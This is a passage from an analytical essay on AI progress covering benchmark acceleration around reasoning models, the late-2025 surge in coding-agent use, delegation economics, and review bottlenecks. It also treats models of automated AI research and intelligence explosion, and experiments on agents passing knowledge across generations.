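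The WeirdML data showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. On this benchmark, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. That would explain the result if reinforcement learning mainly improves the kinds of work it covers. But the study had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

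The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and developers have deliberately sought improvement. They also overlap, since the ECI and the mathematics index share some mathematics tests. The study is good evidence of faster progress in those fields, but it provides little evidence about work such as writing or management, where no program can mark the answer.

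### Whether the change came before reasoning models

Other fits put the change earlier. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to ECI data from December 2021 to December 2025, and the best fit had them meet on 8 April 2024. Progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024.

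An independent analysis of METR's data reached a similar date. The analyst fitted two lines to the record-setting models thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of them. The median break came in late April 2024, and 95% of the breaks came before the middle of May. But Epoch's fit to METR's older data put the break in October 2024, so the date depends heavily on the details of the analysis.

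Part of the disagreement may come from requiring the lines to meet. A fit with this constraint cannot represent a sudden jump, so it accounts for the higher scores after the jump by placing the bend too early. A later update by Epoch AI, using data up to 1 September 2026, fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models. The two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, so a jump in September could look like a bend several months earlier.

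Long written reasoning does not explain all of the faster trend, because models without it were improving quickly too. According to the same update, the highest score among these models rose from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 a year later, a gain of 11 points, compared with 0.3 the year before. This comparison exaggerates the speedup, because GPT-4 had been far ahead of its rivals and they spent most of the earlier year catching up. But 11 points is still more than the 8.3 a year in Epoch's longer series, so something besides long written reasoning was probably speeding up progress.

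Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked is a plausible explanation for the faster trend. Developers could have used it before they trained models to reason at length, and some observers suspected that Anthropic had done so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering when it appeared in June 2024. More and cleaner programming data in training would also have helped. Reinforcement learning from human ratings, which makes chatbots follow instructions, is a poor explanation for the timing, because OpenAI was already using it in InstructGPT in January 2022.

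METR's older estimates also suggest that long reasoning explains only part of the faster trend. In those estimates, which Epoch reproduces, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes and o1-preview, the first reasoning model, had one of 22 minutes. In October 2024 a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but o1-preview clearly did not transform performance on METR's tasks.

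### The jump in years

o1-preview was roughly a year and a half ahead of trend by AI Impacts' method. Epoch AI's study of how long GPT-4 led the index gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 135.9 for o1-preview in September 2024. The record had been rising by 3.3 points a year, so o1-preview's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet equalled 1.8 years of progress, from which the method subtracts the twelve weeks that had passed. The smaller o1-mini, released on the same day, scored 136.6 and was 1.8 years ahead of trend by the same method.

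The result depends heavily on where the earlier trend starts. Epoch's longer series includes models from before GPT-4 and gives o1-preview a slightly lower score of 135.2:

| Start of the earlier trend | Earlier rate, points a year | Jump with o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 10.3 | 0.3 years |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 5.0 | 0.8 years |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.3 | 1.4 years |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 11.2 | 0.2 years |

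The jump looks largest when the trend starts with GPT-4, because this leaves out the rapid progress before GPT-4 and keeps the slow year after it. Starting with Gopher includes the earlier progress, but scores from before 2023 are based on few tests and are very uncertain. Starting with Claude 3 Opus skips most of the slow year but leaves less than four months of data.

o1-preview's score is also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for it is 132.4 to 141.8, which makes the jump from GPT-4 equal to between six months and a little over three years of progress, even if the other scores are exact. METR's older estimates show no jump. The horizon had been doubling about every eight and a half months, and the increase from 19 to 22 minutes was slightly less than that rate would have produced in twelve weeks.

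None of these figures is close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. At 3.3 points a year, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 164 to qualify, which no model in Epoch's data had reached by the beginning of September 2026.

### A change in the rate of progress

Most of the reasoning models' lead came from faster improvement after the initial jump. In Epoch's September 2026 update, the record for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, against 6 for other models. The initial jump, 4.7 points in September 2024, equalled about nine months of progress at the older rate. By June 2026 the reasoning trend line was 18 points above an extension of the older one, a lead of nearly three years. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that lead. This comparison assumes that models without long reasoning would have kept to their old rate, but they might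 have improved faster, given their rapid progress at the end.

AI Impacts' method would miss this slope change, because records come so often that each one gains only a little on the old trend.

Reasoning models resemble the game-changing innovations in Kolodny and colleagues' model of culture in that both change the rate of progress. Growth in that model slows as the population approaches a new steady state, but the ECI record's growth hasn't slowed yet. The record rose by about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025 and from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This steady rate is also some evidence against the curves that steepen without limit, which would have made the second period faster.

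The steeper slope could still be temporary. Developers began with little computation for this kind of reinforcement learning, so they could increase it very quickly. They cannot keep increasing it that fast once it takes up a large share of their budgets. If progress depended on that rapid increase, progress should slow once spending on reinforcement learning grows no faster than spending on everything else. A model of AI progress that treats basic ability and reasoning as separate components, each improving at its own rate, also allows for a slowdown after the recent acceleration.

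Epoch's curves plot ability against calendar time, so part of the bend may reflect a rapid rise in inputs, with each unit of computation adding about as much ability as before. But if weaker models could have learned little from reinforcement learning, spending the same money earlier would have achieved much less. Developers could test this by giving the same reinforcement learning to models of increasing ability. A sharp rise in the benefit at some level of ability would be evidence of a gate, while a steady rise would suggest that the faster trend came mainly from the growth in spending.

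## Coding agents and the shift in use of late 2025

AI companies also used reinforcement learning to improve coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files, runs code and keeps working until it has finished a task. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Over the next few weeks, many programmers began to say that coding agents had suddenly become good enough to do most of their coding.

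The best-known description comes from the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. In a post on 4 January, Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than earlier models, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", so that many harder coding problems became solvable at once. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, as *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports, but Willison's post dates both models to November, as does *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website. Willison has since named GPT-5.1 instead, which did appear in November.

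Willison collected similar reports in *15 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"*. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Paul Ford, who used to run a software firm, dated the change to November. Max Woolf, who had been a sceptic, judged Opus 4.5 and its successors to be an order of magnitude better at coding than models released only months earlier.

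Willison had not noticed any such line on the day of the release. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025), he describes using a preview of the model over a weekend, when it did most of the work on changes to 39 files. After the preview expired, he went back to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then two months old, and kept working at the same pace. He could not name a task that only the new model could do. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (May 2026), he concluded that agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work" in November, and that programmers no longer had to spend most of their time fixing the agents' mistakes.

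### A change in use without a jump in measured ability

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can check before adding them to the main code. The share that the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%, most steeply after the release of Opus 4.5. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also grew faster over those months, but it did not jump at any one release.

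Measured ability did not speed up in the same way. In METR's table of January 2026, the time horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a factor of 1.5 in 109 days. At the rate METR found for the period since 2024, it would have risen by a factor of 2.3. The actual rate was close to the slower average rate since 2019.

METR's estimates are too uncertain to exclude a jump. Even if the figure for GPT-5 is exact, the range for Opus 4.5 is so wide that the horizon could have more than tripled between the two models or fallen by a fifth. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* ran a standard statistical test for breaks in METR's data. The commenter found faster growth from Claude 3.5 Sonnet onwards and no later break, but the test could easily have missed one because there were so few later models.

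Another commenter noted an unusually large gap between the length of task Opus 4.5 completed half the time and the length it completed 80% of the time. If the gap is real, the model's reliability improved less than its 50% figure suggests, and reliability matters most to someone deciding whether to hand over a task.

### When delegation pays

Use can change abruptly while ability improves gradually, because a programmer has to choose between doing a task by hand and delegating it. Delegating means explaining the task, checking the result and putting it right if the agent has failed. On average this takes

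time to explain and check + error rate × time to recover from a failure

Delegation therefore saves time when

error rate < (time by hand − time to explain and check) / time to recover from a failure

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result take 20 minutes. A failure adds 80 minutes, 20 to work out what went wrong and 60 to do the task by hand. The break-even error rate is (60 − 20) / 80 = 50%.

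| Agent's error rate | Average time if delegated | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68 minutes | −8 minutes |
| 55% | 64 minutes | −4 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 0 |
| 45% | 56 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 20% | 36 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 10% | 28 minutes | 32 minutes |

When the error rate falls from 55% to 45%, delegating a task takes only eight minutes less. But a programmer who always picks the faster method goes from delegating none of these tasks to delegating all of them. Demirer and colleagues' model of software production includes a similar all-or-nothing choice, in which a developer at each stage either does the work or reviews an AI's work. They assume this because people typically use a coding tool in one mode at a time.

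Faster checking has the same effect as a better model. If automated tests cut the time needed to explain a task and check the result from 20 minutes to 10, the break-even error rate rises to 62.5%, so an agent that fails 55% of the time becomes worth using. In March 2026 Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used an agent to run about 120 experiments on the company's template software and made the software 53% faster on a benchmark. Willison credits the software's 974 existing tests with making this kind of work possible.

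However few errors an agent makes, delegating a task to it saves no time if explaining the task and checking the work take as long as doing it by hand. One programmer who commented on the LessWrong essay asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, to restore a user's session after a lost connection. The agent could not design a working solution, so the programmer supplied one. The agent wrote the right change into its plan but left it out of the code. When a test exposed the fault, the agent tried a different fix until the programmer told it to reread the plan.

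In the example, delegating breaks even at an error rate of 50%, which is also a model's error rate on tasks as long as its time horizon. If checking and recovery take the same share of the time on longer tasks, the longest task worth delegating was 214 minutes with GPT-5 and 320 minutes with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would then have made tasks of roughly three and a half to five and a half hours worth delegating, but shorter tasks would have been worth delegating to GPT-5 since August. So either agents did worse on programmers' own work than on METR's tasks, or many programmers were not yet delegating tasks that agents could already do.

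Break-even points also differ between people. If they were spread evenly between error rates of 20% and 80%, only a sixth of programmers would switch when the error rate fell from 55% to 45%. If they were spread evenly between 40% and 60%, half would switch. The model explains why one programmer might switch suddenly, but for many to switch within weeks, either their work must have been similar or something else must have led them to reconsider at the same time.

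### Why many programmers switched together

Better software around the models is one possible cause of the shift. *November Inflection* credits the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, and *Claude Codes* notes that the excitement was almost entirely about Claude Code rather than OpenAI's Codex or Google's Jules. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* reports a muted reception for GPT-5.2. New features can change use without a new model. In data from Demirer and colleagues, the number of developers starting to use Codex each week jumped in early June 2025, when OpenAI gave its agents internet access. But Claude Code had been available for months before November, so the software alone does not explain the timing.

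The holidays may explain why some people date the change to December. Willison recalls that many programmers used the break to try the new agents, and that some, including him, got carried away. One of his projects was a slow, insecure version of JavaScript that nobody needed. Free time was probably not the only cause, however, because use at the company that He and colleagues studied kept rising after people went back to work, until April.

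Programmers may also have been influenced by one another's enthusiasm. Their impressions of their own speed are unreliable. Quartz (2026) describes a METR trial in which developers using AI believed they had finished 20% faster but had taken 19% longer. METR later found signs of a speedup with newer tools, but considered the evidence unreliable. Some popular stories were also exaggerated. *Coding agents ARE the new software* (2026) examined the claim that people who had given up coding were rushing back to it, and found only ten such people among about 1,700 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Enthusiasm can explain why people tried the agents at the same time, but not why so many kept using them.

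The remaining explanation is an overhang, a stock of ability that people have not yet learned to use. In 2020, Andy Jones asked whether GPT-3 had revealed an AI overhang, because companies could immediately have built much larger models of the same kind. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* applies the idea to users and suggests that even expert programmers could get roughly tenfold improvements just by using the tools more skilfully. One commenter agreed, saying that just asking Claude Code to review its own work makes the results much better, and argued that companies' working methods may limit agents even more.

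Nobody has measured the tenfold figure, but there is some evidence that AI tools can do more than people use them for. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI and about twice as many after nine months. We would expect this growth if people need time to learn what the tools can do.

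But the models also improved over the same nine months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two causes. They estimated the effect of each new model's release, then repeated the calculation for an invented release in August 2025, when no new model came out. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

The most plausible explanation is that the models improved modestly while much of their existing ability was still unused, and that the holidays and other people's reports led many programmers to try them at about the same time. The Atlantic flight and chain-of-thought prompting also turned earlier progress into a sudden gain, but people could identify what had been missing, which was sufficient range in the first case and a prompting method in the second. Nobody has identified an equally clear obstacle for coding agents.

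### How much more work programmers produced

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and the two dates are too far apart to show whether anything changed suddenly in November. A high share of code written by Claude also doesn't necessarily mean that the company saved much time. In the example above, a programmer who delegates every task to an agent with a 45% error rate saves only four minutes an hour.

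He and colleagues measured output as well as use. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The average number of pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

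AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at April's level of use. Other methods put the average effect after adoption between 14% and 42%, and the lower estimates are not statistically significant. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

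The company was an unusually favourable case because it placed no limit on spending. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The tool's cost per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

### The next bottleneck

Developers can produce more code without more software reaching users. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for a developer who uses all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work unattended.

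| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this by assuming that each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort, much of it human. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. With that value, if the output of the previous stage is multiplied by A, the next stage's output is multiplied by

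(θ / A³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ measures how much the next stage depends on the previous one. If a 1% increase in code raises the next stage's output by 0.5%, θ is 0.5. Doubling the code then raises that stage's output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

These estimates cannot show the effect of the November shift, because the agent users in the study adopted their tools between February and December 2025, mostly before Opus 4.5. They also cover only public code. The gap between commits and releases could shrink, since some of the extra code may not have reached a release yet. But the gap fits Shah and colleagues' bottleneck argument that after a breakthrough in one part of a process, another part soon limits progress.

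At the company in He and colleagues' study, that limit was review. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. Each reviewer handled about twice as many as before, but the share of pull requests reviewed by a person still fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Programs took over much of the reviewing, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

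Other studies have found pressure on reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat its code.

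Reduced human review had not visibly harmed code quality at He and colleagues' company. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing after merging AI-written code. These measures would show a sudden rise in faulty code, but could miss security flaws or code that becomes harder to maintain over several years. Replacing human reviewers with programs is also a form of delegation, and its break-even point is harder to find because a missed fault may not show up for months.

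Even if companies solve the review problem, they still have to find users. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps rose in three of them, sharply in Apple's App Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Either explanation is consistent with the data.

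## Automated AI research and self-sustaining progress

Coding agents write some of the software used to build the next AI models. If AI comes to do most of the research behind new models, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, even if companies hired no more researchers. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion". The threshold would be like that of a nuclear chain reaction, which sustains itself once each fission triggers, on average, at least one more.

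Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow even if AI does all the research. The difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

### The condition for acceleration

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates these two forces with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two such researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes one and a half times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and in the model infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

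Economists describe the same forces with an equation that goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles progress. Below 1, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

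While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies add to it. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, I = cA, and

growth rate of A = θc^λ × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, and slows down if it is smaller. The threshold is therefore r = 1, where

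r = λ / β

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so the pace depends on the values of both exponents, not only on their ratio. The table gives results for β = 1 and for λ = 1.

| r | Length of each doubling if β = 1 | Length of each doubling if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer than the last | 35% longer |
| 0.83 | 12.5% longer | 15% longer |
| 1 | the same | the same |
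| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 11% shorter |
| 3 | 75% shorter | 37% shorter |

For computer chess, where the data are best, Epoch AI estimates r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the estimate is only about one standard error below the threshold. If r were 1.2 and β were 1, all the doublings together would take about 7.7 times as long as the first. If the first took six months, the tenth would take less than two, and efficiency in the model would become infinite in just under four years. In reality, r would fall as software approached the limit of what the computers could do.

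AI can set off the acceleration without raising r, by taking over research from people. r then determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

### Whether r exceeds 1

Analysts can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect several such estimates by Epoch AI. The median for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates are 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures measure efficiency and mostly leave out new abilities and the gains from better prompting and tools. Eth and Davidson think that including either could double r, and their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

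They then cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly. That range extends well below the threshold, and its upper part depends on their judgement about gains that are hard to measure. Their argument makes a software-only acceleration a serious possibility, but the data cannot establish that it is more likely than not. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

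The main dispute is over experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of computers can train only so many. Suppose that research effort is the square root of the number of AI researchers times the number of experiments. If the number of experiments cannot grow, doubling the efficiency of the software raises effort by only 41%, and r must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. In general, if effort rises by p% for each 1% gain in efficiency, the condition is

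r × p > 1

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If the same computers can run twice as many experiments whenever efficiency doubles, p and the threshold for r both return to 1. They add that AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, and work on prompting and tools, which need less computing power.

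This reply works only if experiments of a constant size remain informative. The forecasts of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models suggest that small experiments can reveal a lot, but some methods may work only at a large scale. Each increase in computing power may also have given researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries, which would run out if computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiments. They suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

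Training time could also hold progress back, since the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train models faster. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable. They conclude that training time would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it. But a tenfold gain is only about two-thirds as many doublings as a 30-fold gain. If only the tenfold gain raised research effort, r would have to exceed about 1.5 for progress to accelerate.

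### Smooth in research effort, abrupt in time

Eth and Davidson stress that their argument does not depend on a discontinuous jump in what AI can do. If λ = 1, software doubles r times whenever the total research done so far doubles, whether people or AI systems do the research. Progress could therefore become abrupt over calendar time even if it stays smooth relative to research effort.

Progress could be fast for a while even below the threshold. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months. The computers that train a model can then run a huge number of copies of it, so Eth and Davidson guess that the first fully automated research would cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling takes 30 days and r is 0.7, each later one takes 35% longer, but software still becomes 32 times as efficient after five doublings, in about 300 days.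 At r = 1.2 and λ = 1, the same gain takes about 120 days. In the first year, the sudden increase in research effort matters at least as much as whether r is above or below 1.

The change would be less abrupt if AI took over research gradually, but equal steps in automation do not have equal effects. Suppose that AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. By a rule known as Amdahl's law, the greatest possible speedup is

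1 / share of the work that people still do

The speedup is twofold when AI does half the work, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. The last few human tasks therefore matter most, as do the last unreliable steps in a chain. But even a tenfold speedup, with humans still doing 10% of the work, would transform the field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it.

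Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint.

### How much of AI research is automated

Tests of AI systems reveal little about how much research the systems do in practice. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published result from the original code and data, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But reproducing research is only a prerequisite for doing it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes tracking what happens inside companies, including how much of their research spending goes on capital rather than labour.

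In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of this kind. It uses Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

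IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic grouped about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how the company carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

The scale may make the rise in Claude's share within six months look more sudden, and more like the crossing of a threshold, than it was. Only work that reaches level 4 counts toward the 26%, so many tasks that had improved gradually could have reached that level within a few months. Outsiders also cannot easily check the ratings, which the company's own models made from internal records. The index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. Claude could lead a quarter of the work but save less than a quarter of the time if people still do the slowest parts.

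### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop while people still do part of the research. They call progress self-sustaining if it accelerates without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. This condition amounts to r × p > 1, where p now measures how much present AI adds to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. A tripling in efficiency corresponds to about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on Epoch's data. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. They estimate from reported gains in engineers' productivity that each point has added only about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points would not quite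 double research effort, and r × p is about 0.6. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be growing.

They describe the estimate as very rough, and small changes to it can reverse the conclusion. One study they cite puts total software progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, r rises to about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% per point, less than the 9% they estimate. But effort may be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort grew fivefold a year while software efficiency tripled, the required gain would rise to about 23% per point.

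The 9% is also uncertain because it depends on staff's own reports. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about four times. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR warns that such surveys seldom give well-calibrated answers.

Even if the loop became strong enough, the acceleration might be only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, training would be only twice as efficient. Some methods also have a natural ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency.

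The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at other work. Progress in AI research would then speed up while economic output hardly changed.

However, hardware is unlikely to stay fixed, because better AI can earn more money, which pays for more computers. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of such economic loops to that of the software loop, and progress sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. If the software loop contributed 0.6, the economic loops would need to contribute more than 0.4. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

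### Whether AI agents build on one another's knowledge

An automated research group would also have to keep what it learned. Developers can copy a trained model exactly, but the copy does not include what an agent discovers while working on a task. The agent has to pass its discoveries on in some other form, and its successor can read only a limited amount of text. Groups of agents therefore face a version of the copying problem in Henrich's model of Tasmania.

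According to *Time Without Death* (2026), earlier experiments with reinforcement-learning agents showed that accumulation across generations can emerge. *Language and Experience* (2025) reports chains of ten generations in each of ten games. Later generations did better than the first in every game that the first had not already mastered. In two games, some generations did worse than earlier ones. Not all of these setbacks came from lost knowledge, since in one of the games a single wrong push could make a puzzle unsolvable.

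Agents based on language models can also build on shared records. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents reused and extended objects and texts that others had left, and their culture gradually became more complex. When the researchers made these objects and texts invisible, the agents' work became isolated and repetitive, and their culture stopped accumulating. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes a system that instead builds culture into the models themselves, by storing the best solutions agents have found and training every agent on them.

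Inventing a skill may require more ability than using it. In *GlossoGen* (2026), only sufficiently strong models could develop new languages, but weaker models could learn some of them. A group could therefore keep skills that most of its members could not have invented.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measures how much agents lose when they pass on what they have learned. The experiment uses 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In each attempt, or life, an agent scores from 0 to 5. Agents score at most 2.2 on average when they know nothing about a world, and at least 4.6 when given a designer's 300-character summary of its rules. Liu compared a single agent that plays eight lives and remembers everything to a chain of eight agents that play one life each and pass only a 300-character note to the next.

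All six models learned something through the chain, but less than they learned alone. The chains' gains were 19% to 48% smaller than those a single agent made from its experience. After eight generations, the chains performed about as well as a single agent did after two and a half to four lives.

To find the cause, Liu ran more versions on the worlds where each model lost the most. The table shows the average scores of OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol over the last four lives.

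| What each new agent has | What the writer of the note has read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier lives | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had done the recorded work itself. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered the score somewhat, but most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous one. For the weakest of the three models in this part of the study, a single summary lowered the score as much as repeated summaries did.

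When a note by gpt-6.1-sol had a fact right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time. Errors were rare, but 60% of them reappeared in the next note and only 16% were corrected. Missing facts were a larger problem, since only 14% of them appeared in the next note. A chain that loses 11% of its correct facts per generation and gains 14% of the missing ones should reach a steady state with about 56% of the facts correct. The actual share levelled off at 50%.

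Liu attributes the missing facts to rules that become clear only when an agent compares observations from several lives. An agent that has seen one life does not know which observations matter, so it leaves them out of its note, and its successor cannot make the comparison. The results for gpt-6.1-sol fit this explanation. The chain lost almost nothing in worlds that a single agent solved within two lives, and about one point in worlds that took a single agent more than four lives or that it never solved. Stronger models still had losses, but in harder worlds. Asking for a more careful or more structured note made little difference.

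These worlds are much simpler than AI research, and Liu does not claim that losses in real work would be as large. Each generation in the chains also had only one agent, so no agent could choose the best of several notes the way Henrich's learners choose the best person to copy. The chains therefore cannot show whether a larger group would retain more.

The chains also did not achieve cumulative culture in the full sense, because a single agent with the same number of lives learned more than the whole chain. An automated research group could avoid much of the loss by storing complete records and basing each summary on them, which human groups could not do before the invention of writing. This becomes harder once the records are too long for any one agent to read.
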